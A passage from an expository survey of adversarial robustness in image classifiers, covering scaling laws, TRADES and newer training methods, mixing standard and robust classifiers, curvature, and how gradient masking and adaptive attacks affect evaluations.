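L is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, and only better images can lower it. A second fit gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

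Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic pictures and some real CIFAR-10 pictures. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Its clean accuracy is only one or two points below a typical standard WideResNet's, so data and size together removed most of the usual loss in clean accuracy. It is unclear how accurate a standard network would be if it trained on the same 300 million pictures.

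The law also showed that earlier networks were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, using the same computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

According to the formula, making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would take 100 times as much computation and add only about four points of robust accuracy. Even with unlimited size and data, robust accuracy would reach only about 84% with pictures of the same quality, or 90% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

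These limits hold for one family of networks and one training method, and the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. Another formula fitted to the same experiments has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. A better design or training method could change the constants.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. To check, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network, first the attacked versions and then the originals. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

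This is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label. The direct count is lower, at 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. GPT-4 also classified the attacked pictures, and the researchers called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave it the correct label. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the humans' is 96.46%.

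The study is too small to be conclusive, and all three participants knew the project. They also misread more than a tenth of the original pictures, so perhaps a third of the human errors were unrelated to the attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence.

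Still, the invalid pictures weaken the usual tests' assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If it sometimes does, some of the errors counted against robust networks are reasonable answers, and judging a perturbed picture by its own label, as Pang and colleagues propose, would make a practical difference.

### Measurements since 2024

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far larger sets, which fits the CIFAR-10 scaling law, where picture quality is also important. The models were trained in several ways,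 some without labels, so the percentages don't apply directly to adversarial training.

In a larger study of people, Reznik and colleagues found evidence that robust networks still categorise pictures differently from humans. They generated 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. This is partly a result of the design, because only one classifier in a pair can match a given person's choice. The better evidence is that 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

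## Training and combining classifiers to gain both properties

Larger networks and more training images raise both clean and robust accuracy, but they take a great deal of computation. One approach that takes less computation keeps the data and the network fixed and changes the training loss. Another combines a standard classifier with a robust one without changing how either is trained. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, and most recent training methods build on it or are compared with it.

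### TRADES

A classifier can get an attacked picture wrong in two ways. It may already mislabel the unperturbed picture, or it may label that picture correctly and change its answer under attack. No picture belongs to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its predicted label changes.

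Ordinary adversarial training uses a single loss on perturbed pictures. TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the picture x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The second term penalises any change in the output under attack, regardless of the correct label. β sets the weight of the second term.

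Training can't minimise the two errors directly, because an error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues minimise a smooth upper bound instead. With two labels, a classifier can compute one score f(x) and use its sign as the label. A perturbed picture x′ has crossed the boundary if f(x) · f(x′) is zero or negative. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is at least 1 for every such product z, so its average under the worst perturbations is never below the boundary error. Lowering this average therefore lowers the upper bound on the boundary error. The KL term extends this method to more than two labels, but without the same proof.

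An example from the paper shows what β does at its extremes. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stretches of length ε. A very small β leads to the most accurate classifier, which is always right on clean data and always wrong under attack. With a very large β, the result is a classifier that labels every input positive and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

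On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with different values of β and tested each with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The boundary error is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under this attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
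| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and adds only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

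Changing β moves a network along a trade-off curve, but TRADES improves on ordinary adversarial training only if its curve is better. The original results suggested that it was. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with β = 1 had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the network from Mądry's group. With β = 6, clean accuracy was 84.92% and robust accuracy was 56.61%, though RobustBench lists this network's robust accuracy as 53.08% under AutoAttack.

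Later evidence is less favourable to TRADES. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) cites work by Sven Gowal and colleagues in which ordinary adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs when only the training budget changed. In Hou and Liu's own tests, ordinary adversarial training beat TRADES with a weight of 2 on both clean and robust accuracy. But their TRADES network with a weight of 0.2 had 3.31% robust accuracy, compared with the 37.71% that Zhang and colleagues measured, so they may not have tuned it well.

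### Conflict between parameter gradients

A loss with a clean part and an adversarial part can be hard to minimise if the two parts require opposite changes to the network. Here g_c and g_a are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to the parameters θ. These gradients, which training uses to change the network, are different from the input gradients that an attacker uses to change the picture.

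For example, suppose a network has two parameters, with clean-loss gradient g_c = (1, 0) and adversarial-loss gradient g_a = (−1.8, 2.4). The cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.6, so they conflict. Their average is (−0.4, 1.2). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a small step based on this average lowers the adversarial loss but raises the clean loss.

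Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that such conflicts explain why a fixed weighted average of the two losses gives a poor trade-off. They measure conflict by

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

For small perturbations, g_a is roughly g_c plus a term proportional to δ. This implies an upper limit on μ that grows with ε² under an ℓ2 budget, and also with the number of pixel values under an ℓ∞ budget. A test of this result used a linear classifier for handwritten 1s and 2s, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. As the budget ε rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew nearly in proportion to ε², and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

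This is weak evidence that conflict causes the trade-off. A larger budget would lower both accuracies even without conflict, and μ is positive whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below 1, even if they point in nearly the same direction.

The method sets a minimum cosine γ, such as 0.8, between the training update and the clean gradient g_c. If the cosine between the adversarial gradient g_a and g_c is below γ, the method adds just enough of g_c to g_a to reach it. In the example, it adds (5, 0), and the update becomes (3.2, 2.4). If the cosine is already above γ, the method uses g_c alone.

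This prioritizes clean accuracy over robustness. The update (3.2, 2.4) is perpendicular to g_a, so a small step lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss about the same. If the gradients conflicted more strongly, the step would raise the adversarial loss.

The published results show a pattern typical of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method had 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD, against 82.39% and 47.03% for the weighted average. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 35.17%, and with γ = 0.9 it was 24.72%. Accuracy under PGD also stayed at 70.33% when the perturbation budget rose to 32/255, four times the usual size.

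Xue and colleagues argue against this explanation with results from Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Their method beat the weighted average in that test too. However, the test was probably too weak to rule out masking, because a network with no adversarial training kept 70.3% accuracy, and standard networks normally have almost no robustness at 8/255.

### Mixed clean and adversarial statistics

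Waseda and colleagues studied a different conflict, between classifying pictures correctly and keeping the network's internal representation stable under attack. Let z be the activations in a late layer for the clean picture and z′ those for the perturbed one. Their starting point is a loss with three parts:

clean loss + adversarial loss + w · distance(z, z′)

Training can shrink the distance by moving z′, the representation of the attacked picture, towards z, the representation of the clean picture, which removes the effect of the attack. It can also move z towards z′, which makes the representation of the clean picture worse. With this loss, the gradients of the distance loss and the classification loss had opposite signs for more than 40% of the parameters. The first remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats z as a constant during the update so that only z′ moves.

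The second remedy concerns batch normalisation, a common layer that subtracts the average activation in a batch of pictures and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron's activations have mean 0 on clean pictures and mean 2 on perturbed ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. After normalisation, the clean activations have mean −0.71 and the perturbed ones 0.71, so the layer centres neither group on 0. Waseda and colleagues give each group its own normalisation layers during training and share all other parameters. At test time, every picture goes through the normalisation layers trained on perturbed pictures.

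Their experiments suggest that the mixed statistics matter more than the gradient conflict. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the cosine between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. Separate normalisation alone hardly changed the cosine, but it raised clean accuracy to 84.35% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.96%. In a WideResNet-34-10, separate normalisation raised robust accuracy from 41.17% to 47.31% while the cosine stayed near zero.

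The stop-gradient helped once the normalisation statistics were separate. With both changes, the ResNet-18 reached 85.51% clean and 49.30% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding the stop-gradient to separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04% and barely changed robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient weakens the pressure to keep z and z′ close, which worsens the mixing of statistics unless the normalisation layers are separate. They also add a small network that predicts z from z′, which makes training more stable.

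When Waseda and colleagues tested a finished network with the normalisation layers trained on clean pictures, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The same shared parameters can therefore support either an accurate classifier or a robust one, depending on the normalisation layers. The method doesn't apply directly to transformers, which normally use a different kind of normalisation.

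### Dummy classes and an attack adapted to them

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that the usual training goal, which gives a clean picture and its perturbed version the same label, is too strict. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different robust training method, and attacked them all. For more than 80% of the test pictures, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the attacked pictures fooled all four.

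One method adds a dummy class for every real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. In training, the label for a clean picture of a cat is mostly "cat" and partly "dummy cat", and the label for a perturbed picture is the reverse. At test time, a final step outside the network changes "dummy cat" back to "cat". Splitting the labels is important, because a network trained with clean pictures entirely in the real classes and perturbed ones entirely in the dummy classes did very well against the PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

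With split labels, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%. A gain of nearly 12 points in robust accuracy without extra data would have been remarkable.

Most of the measured robustness disappeared under a better attack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that AutoAttack tries to make some other score exceed the score for the true class. On these networks, the easiest way to do that is to raise the score for the matching dummy class, which the final step turns back into the correct answer. A successful attack on a cat must instead satisfy

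max(score of "cat", score of "dummy cat") < highest score of any other class

Their attack lowers both cat scores together and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. In three steps, it lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did in 4,900. With 1,000 steps, it reduced robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%, below the 46.74% that ordinary adversarial training had under AutoAttack. Two other dummy-class networks fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. The dummy classes therefore seem to have made the networks less robust, though the gain in clean accuracy was real.

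### Whether robust training enforces too much stability

Yanyun Wang and Li Liu, who also worked on the dummy-class method, offered another explanation in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They found that when a robust network is attacked, its internal representation changes less for the pictures it misclassifies than for those it still classifies correctly. With standard training, the representation changes more for the failures. The finding contradicts a common assumption that a robust network has learned its failure cases least well. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training enforces too much stability on hard pictures, so the network doesn't use information in the perturbation that could help place the boundary. Their training method instead encourages the representation to change smoothly as the perturbation grows.

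Pictures close to the boundary need only a small change in representation to get a different label, which could explain why failures show smaller changes even if too much stability does no harm. Waseda and colleagues' results give some independent support to the idea that too much stability is harmful. Their original three-part loss made clean and perturbed representations almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985, but gave lower clean and robust accuracy than their final method, whose cosine similarity was 0.9450.

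*Robust Alignment*, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, turns smooth change into an explicit target. If Δ is the full perturbation and h is the representation in any layer, the ideal is

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + Δ) − h(x)), for every μ from 0 to 1

A tenth of the perturbation should thus cause a tenth of the change. The method uses weaker perturbations for training pictures near the boundary, which had barely affected robustness in the group's earlier test. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, such as different crops, then perturbs both and blends them. An added loss trains the network to make its output for the blend match the same blend of its outputs for the unperturbed copies.

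This loss is closer to TRADES than its stated philosophy suggests. If the blend consists entirely of one copy, the loss reduces to penalising differences between the outputs with and without the perturbation. Wang and colleagues also prove that training for consistent outputs can close the gap between standard and robust learning for the normally distributed data that Schmidt and colleagues studied. However, the proof relies on new unlabelled examples, while the method uses altered copies of the existing training pictures.

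### Results against each method's own baseline

The table compares each of four training methods with its own baseline. All the networks are ResNet-18s tested on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

| Method | Baseline clean | Baseline robust | Clean with method | Robust with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.77% | 42.42% | 81.25% | 48.54% |
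| Stop-gradient and separate normalisation | 83.77% | 42.42% | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Conflict-aware training, γ = 0.8 | 82.39% | – | 86.59% | 35.17% |
| Dummy classes | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% (29.52% under the adapted attack) |

The rows come from different experiments, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Training ran for 100 rounds in some and 200 in others, and the learning rates differed. Xue and colleagues' baseline averages the clean and adversarial losses, and their tables have no AutoAttack figure for it. The other baselines use ordinary adversarial training.

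The baselines also matter a great deal. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.42% robust accuracy in Waseda and colleagues' experiments (the source of the first two rows) and 46.74% in the dummy-class paper. This 4.3-point difference is larger than many published improvements. TRADES raised robust accuracy by 6.1 points in the first set of experiments but only 0.9 in the second, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

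Separate normalisation with a stop-gradient is the best supported of these methods, because it improved both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack on several datasets and two network designs. But its gain in robust accuracy would be about 2 points, rather than 7, against the stronger baseline. LBGAT, an older method that uses a standard network to guide the training of a robust one, had already reached 85.00% clean and 48.85% robust accuracy in the same experiments. The newer method's main advantage over LBGAT is therefore 2.8 points of clean accuracy.

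### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A system can also keep two finished classifiers and combine their answers. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixes their output probabilities. If g_k is the standard classifier's probability for label k and h_k the robust classifier's, the mixed value is

m_k = (1 − α) · g_k + α · h_k

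and the system returns the label with the largest m_k. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. It can be fixed, or an additional small network can choose it for each picture.

At first sight, the attacker only needs to fool the standard classifier. In the worst case, that classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 1. The mixture still returns the correct label if the robust classifier's probability for it is ahead of every other label by more than

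t = (1 − α) / α

This is only possible if α is above one half. On a clean picture, if the standard classifier gives the correct label a probability close to 1, it corrects a mistake by the robust classifier as long as the robust classifier puts the wrong label ahead by less than t.

With α = 0.8, for example, t is 0.25. Suppose the robust classifier gives a clean image of a cat 42% for "cat" and 55% for "dog", while the standard one gives 99% and 1%. The mixed values are 53.4% and 44.2%, so the system correctly predicts "cat". Under attack, the standard classifier might give "dog" 100%, while the robust one still gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 25%. The mixed values are 56% and 40%, and the prediction is still "cat".

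The method therefore works when the robust classifier has a wide margin on attacked images it classifies correctly and a narrow margin on clean images it misclassifies. If the two margins were equally wide, no α could both keep the correct answers and fix the mistakes.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) makes this difference in confidence larger without any retraining. It applies a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to the robust classifier's scores and searches for the best values of these parameters and α. For example, if two labels have scores a and −a, their probabilities differ by 0.46 when a is 0.5 and by 0.91 when a is 1.5. Cubing the scores changes these differences to 0.12 and 0.998, so weak preferences become weaker and strong ones stronger, without changing the preferred label. In the experiments, the function hardly changed the accuracy of the separate classifiers, so the better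 trade-off came from the changed confidence.

The next table compares MixedNUTS with the best single robust network on each RobustBench ℓ∞ track.

| Dataset | MixedNUTS clean | MixedNUTS robust | Best single network clean | Best single network robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

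Mixing helps most on CIFAR-100, where robust networks lose the most clean accuracy. There is less to recover on CIFAR-10, and MixedNUTS had to use an older, weaker robust classifier there because the best single network appeared later. The earlier version, which uses a network to choose α, has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

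Some of the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS comes from extra data, because its standard classifiers were pretrained on large datasets. It also runs both networks on every image, which roughly doubles the computation if they are similar in size. The ImageNet pair has 394.5 million parameters, about twice as many as a Swin-L alone.

A fair test must attack the combined classifier. A perturbation that fools only the standard classifier may fail because the robust one still favors the correct label strongly enough to keep the combined answer correct, and a perturbation designed only for the robust classifier doesn't exploit how easily the standard one changes its answer. The attacker should follow the gradients of both networks at once to raise the mixed value of one wrong label above that of the correct label. If another network sets α, the attack should also include that network's gradient, since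 a perturbation might lower α. Where the nonlinear function flattens the gradient, the attacker can use a smooth approximation, as testers did for MeanSparse. Bai tested the mixture with AutoAttack and with attacks adapted to the mixture, and the dummy-class results show why the adapted attacks are needed.

### One network for several budgets

Training at one fixed perturbation budget can make a network specialise in that budget. The extreme case occurs when adversarial training uses a single gradient step to save computation. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show that a network trained this way at 8/255 can resist one-step attacks of 6/255 but often fail at 2/255. Training with many steps is more reliable, but a network trained at a large budget still loses clean accuracy, and one trained at a small budget fails against stronger attacks.

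In September 2026, Hou and Liu proposed a network that takes the budget as a second input. A small added network converts ε into a scale and an offset for each channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. The main network then changes its activations F to

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F + B(ε)

where Γ sets the scale and B the offset. During training, the budget varies between 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The additions increase the size of a ResNet-18 by 4.6% and its computation by less than 0.1%. Five separate networks would need five times the parameters.

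The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD. The first three rows are separate networks, each trained at one budget, and the last three are the same multi-budget network with different settings.

| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without attacks | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
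| Trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Multi-budget, set to the true budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Multi-budget, always set to 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| Multi-budget, always set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

When set to the true attack budget, the network comes within 1.3 points of the standard classifier on clean images and beats the specialised network at 8/255. But no single setting gives both 93.85% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy. The network needs the attack strength as an input, and an attacker has no reason to reveal it. Hou and Liu leave detecting an unknown budget to future work.

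Keeping the setting at 8/255 needs no such knowledge, so the last row allows a fairer comparison with ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on clean pictures and 2.1 points higher at 8/255. It was also higher at budgets absent from training, such as 6/255, where it was 57.63% against 54.47%. Training at several budgets seems to help even when the setting never changes. An ordinary network trained on evenly mixed budgets reached 87.59% clean accuracy but only 39.21% at 8/255, so the added scales and offsets probably matter too.

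The results are worse on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes. When set to the true budget, a multi-budget WideResNet-28-10 had 68.48% clean accuracy, close to the standard network's 69.84%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for the network trained at that budget.

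## What input gradients show in standard and robust classifiers

Robust training changes a network's input gradient as well as its accuracy. A gradient attack works only if the gradient is a good guide, and "good" can mean three things:

- The gradient predicts how the network's own loss changes across the whole perturbation budget, and not only right beside the picture.
- The gradient follows directions in which real pictures of different classes differ, so people can often recognise edges or parts of an object in it.
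- The gradient agrees with the gradients of other networks at the same picture.

A gradient can predict a classifier's score accurately without reflecting what the classes look like. For example, the score of a linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker can use it to predict the score exactly at any distance from an input. But that gradient has nothing to do with what cats and dogs look like.

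### How curvature limits the gradient

The one-step attack treats the loss as a straight slope. A Taylor expansion adds a term for how the loss bends:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ

Here g is the input gradient at the picture x, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. At the perturbed picture x + δ, the gradient is about g + Hδ. If H is zero, the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget, and a single step finds the worst perturbation. If H is large, the gradient at x poorly approximates the gradient even a short distance away. A network is smooth if its input gradient changes little as the input changes.

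The loss can bend more in some directions than in others. Write ν for the largest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of H) and u for its direction, with length 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can move a distance ε forwards or backwards along u, and can choose the way in which the gradient also raises the loss. As long as the expansion holds, the worst-case loss is therefore at least

L(x) + ε · |g · u| + ½ · ε² · ν

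Ordinary training lowers only the first term. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, so it also has to keep ν small, and the penalty on ν grows with the square of the budget. Training on one-step examples doesn't have the same effect, because it tests the loss only at the point where a single step lands, and the loss can still be high elsewhere within the budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the same expansion to estimate how far a picture is from the nearest mistake. Suppose that the label changes once the loss has risen by c, and that g points along u. The distance r then satisfies ‖g‖r + ½νr² = c, which gives

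r = (‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

For example, let ‖g‖ be 1 and c be 0.5. Without curvature, the distance is 0.5. A curvature of 10 reduces it to 0.23, and a curvature of 100 to 0.09. At a distance of 0.09, the rise in loss estimated from the gradient alone is 0.09, while the true rise is 0.5. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and gradient at a picture, even though fooling one takes a perturbation more than five times as large as fooling the other.

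If g doesn't point exactly along u, the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between g and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The fine-tuning trained a standard network on adversarial examples for 20 more rounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. Exact second derivatives would be uninformative because many networks consist of linear pieces and bend only where the pieces meet. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature, most of which had been in a few directions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

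| Network | FGSM, one step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

A one-step attack is far weaker than a 20-step attack against the standard network, but only about four points weaker against the fine-tuned network, because the fine-tuned network's gradient stays accurate across the perturbation budget. The fine-tuned network is also harder to fool. The more linear network is therefore the more robust one here, which counts against the early view that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

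To test whether low curvature causes robustness, the researchers fine-tuned networks without adversarial examples. Instead they added a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short distance h:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is the direction given by the signs of the gradient. At a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 81.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training gave 79.4% and 43.7%, and ordinary training 94.9% and 0.0%. The penalty alone therefore produced about five-sixths of the robustness, at a similar cost in clean accuracy. It doesn't isolate curvature completely, because shrinking the whole gradient also lowers the penalty.

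### Gradient masking

According to the same expansion, small gradients should also make a network more robust. But they are an unreliable sign of robustness, because a network can have small or misleading gradients and still be easy to fool, a problem called gradient masking. In the geometric account of *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), real robustness moves the decision boundary farther from the picture, while masking only changes the direction of the gradient. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

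Input gradients can vanish through saturation, the rounding to zero that Croce and Hein blamed for some of PGD's failures. With two labels and 32-bit arithmetic, it is enough for the correct label's score to exceed the other by 110. Gradients can also vanish, or become enormous, when a defence passes an image through a network many times before classifying it.

Randomness has a similar effect. Some defences randomly resize the image or add noise to it each time, so a gradient computed for one random version may not help an attacker with the next. Attackers usually get around this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradients over many versions.

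Other defences include a step that has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.05. Both 0.31 and 0.311 then become 0.30, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can raise 0.31 to 0.341, which rounds to 0.35. The network then receives a change of 0.05, which is larger than the change the attacker made. BPDA, the technique that testers used against MeanSparse, can avoid the zero gradient by keeping the rounding when it computes the label and skipping it when it computes the gradient.

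Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical guarantee. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using expectation over transformation, BPDA and, for repeated passes, a change of variables that keeps the gradient usable. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. The remaining two of the nine used adversarial training, and one of these, from Mądry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

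They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with an unlimited budget.

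In each case the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found. With an unlimited budget, for instance, an attacker could replace the picture with one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. The conflict-aware network described earlier showed the fourth sign, since it kept 70% accuracy under PGD at four times the usual budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, a small ResNet showed the fifth sign. It kept 16% accuracy under a many-step attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value. The researchers found masking in all the many-step attacks that used the cross-entropy loss on this network.

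The curvature penalty did better in such tests. A larger network trained with it had 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 41.1% under 100 steps. A gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the true robustness may be lower.

A defence may mask its gradients without showing any of the five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat these signs as a sufficient test. Looking for suspicious components isn't enough either, because *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

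### A defence that AutoAttack failed to break

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, combines several causes of gradient masking. It makes noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of one network, and combines the answers with a function that sorts the scores and picks one near the top. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss in two directions around a picture. The surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers switched off the defence's randomness.

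They also used a test with a known answer. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that misses some of these examples is too weak. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

The next table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as PGD was adapted to the defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each figure is an average of ten runs on 100 test images.

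| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version that simply averages the answers | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments, including a different loss | 11.3% |

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of this defence by about 50 points. Attacks also need checking, since a bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version.

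### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradients of standard and robust networks as images, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object. Researchers call the latter perceptually aligned gradients.

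The difference is easier to see when an attacker takes many steps with a large budget. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 4.7, about 15 times the budget used in training. Attacking a standard network produced a noisy version of the original picture, while attacking a robust network often produced an image that looked like another class. This is some evidence against gradient masking in these robust networks, since following their gradients eventually leads to a different class. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that robust networks resemble human vision more closely because people also ignore small pixel changes.

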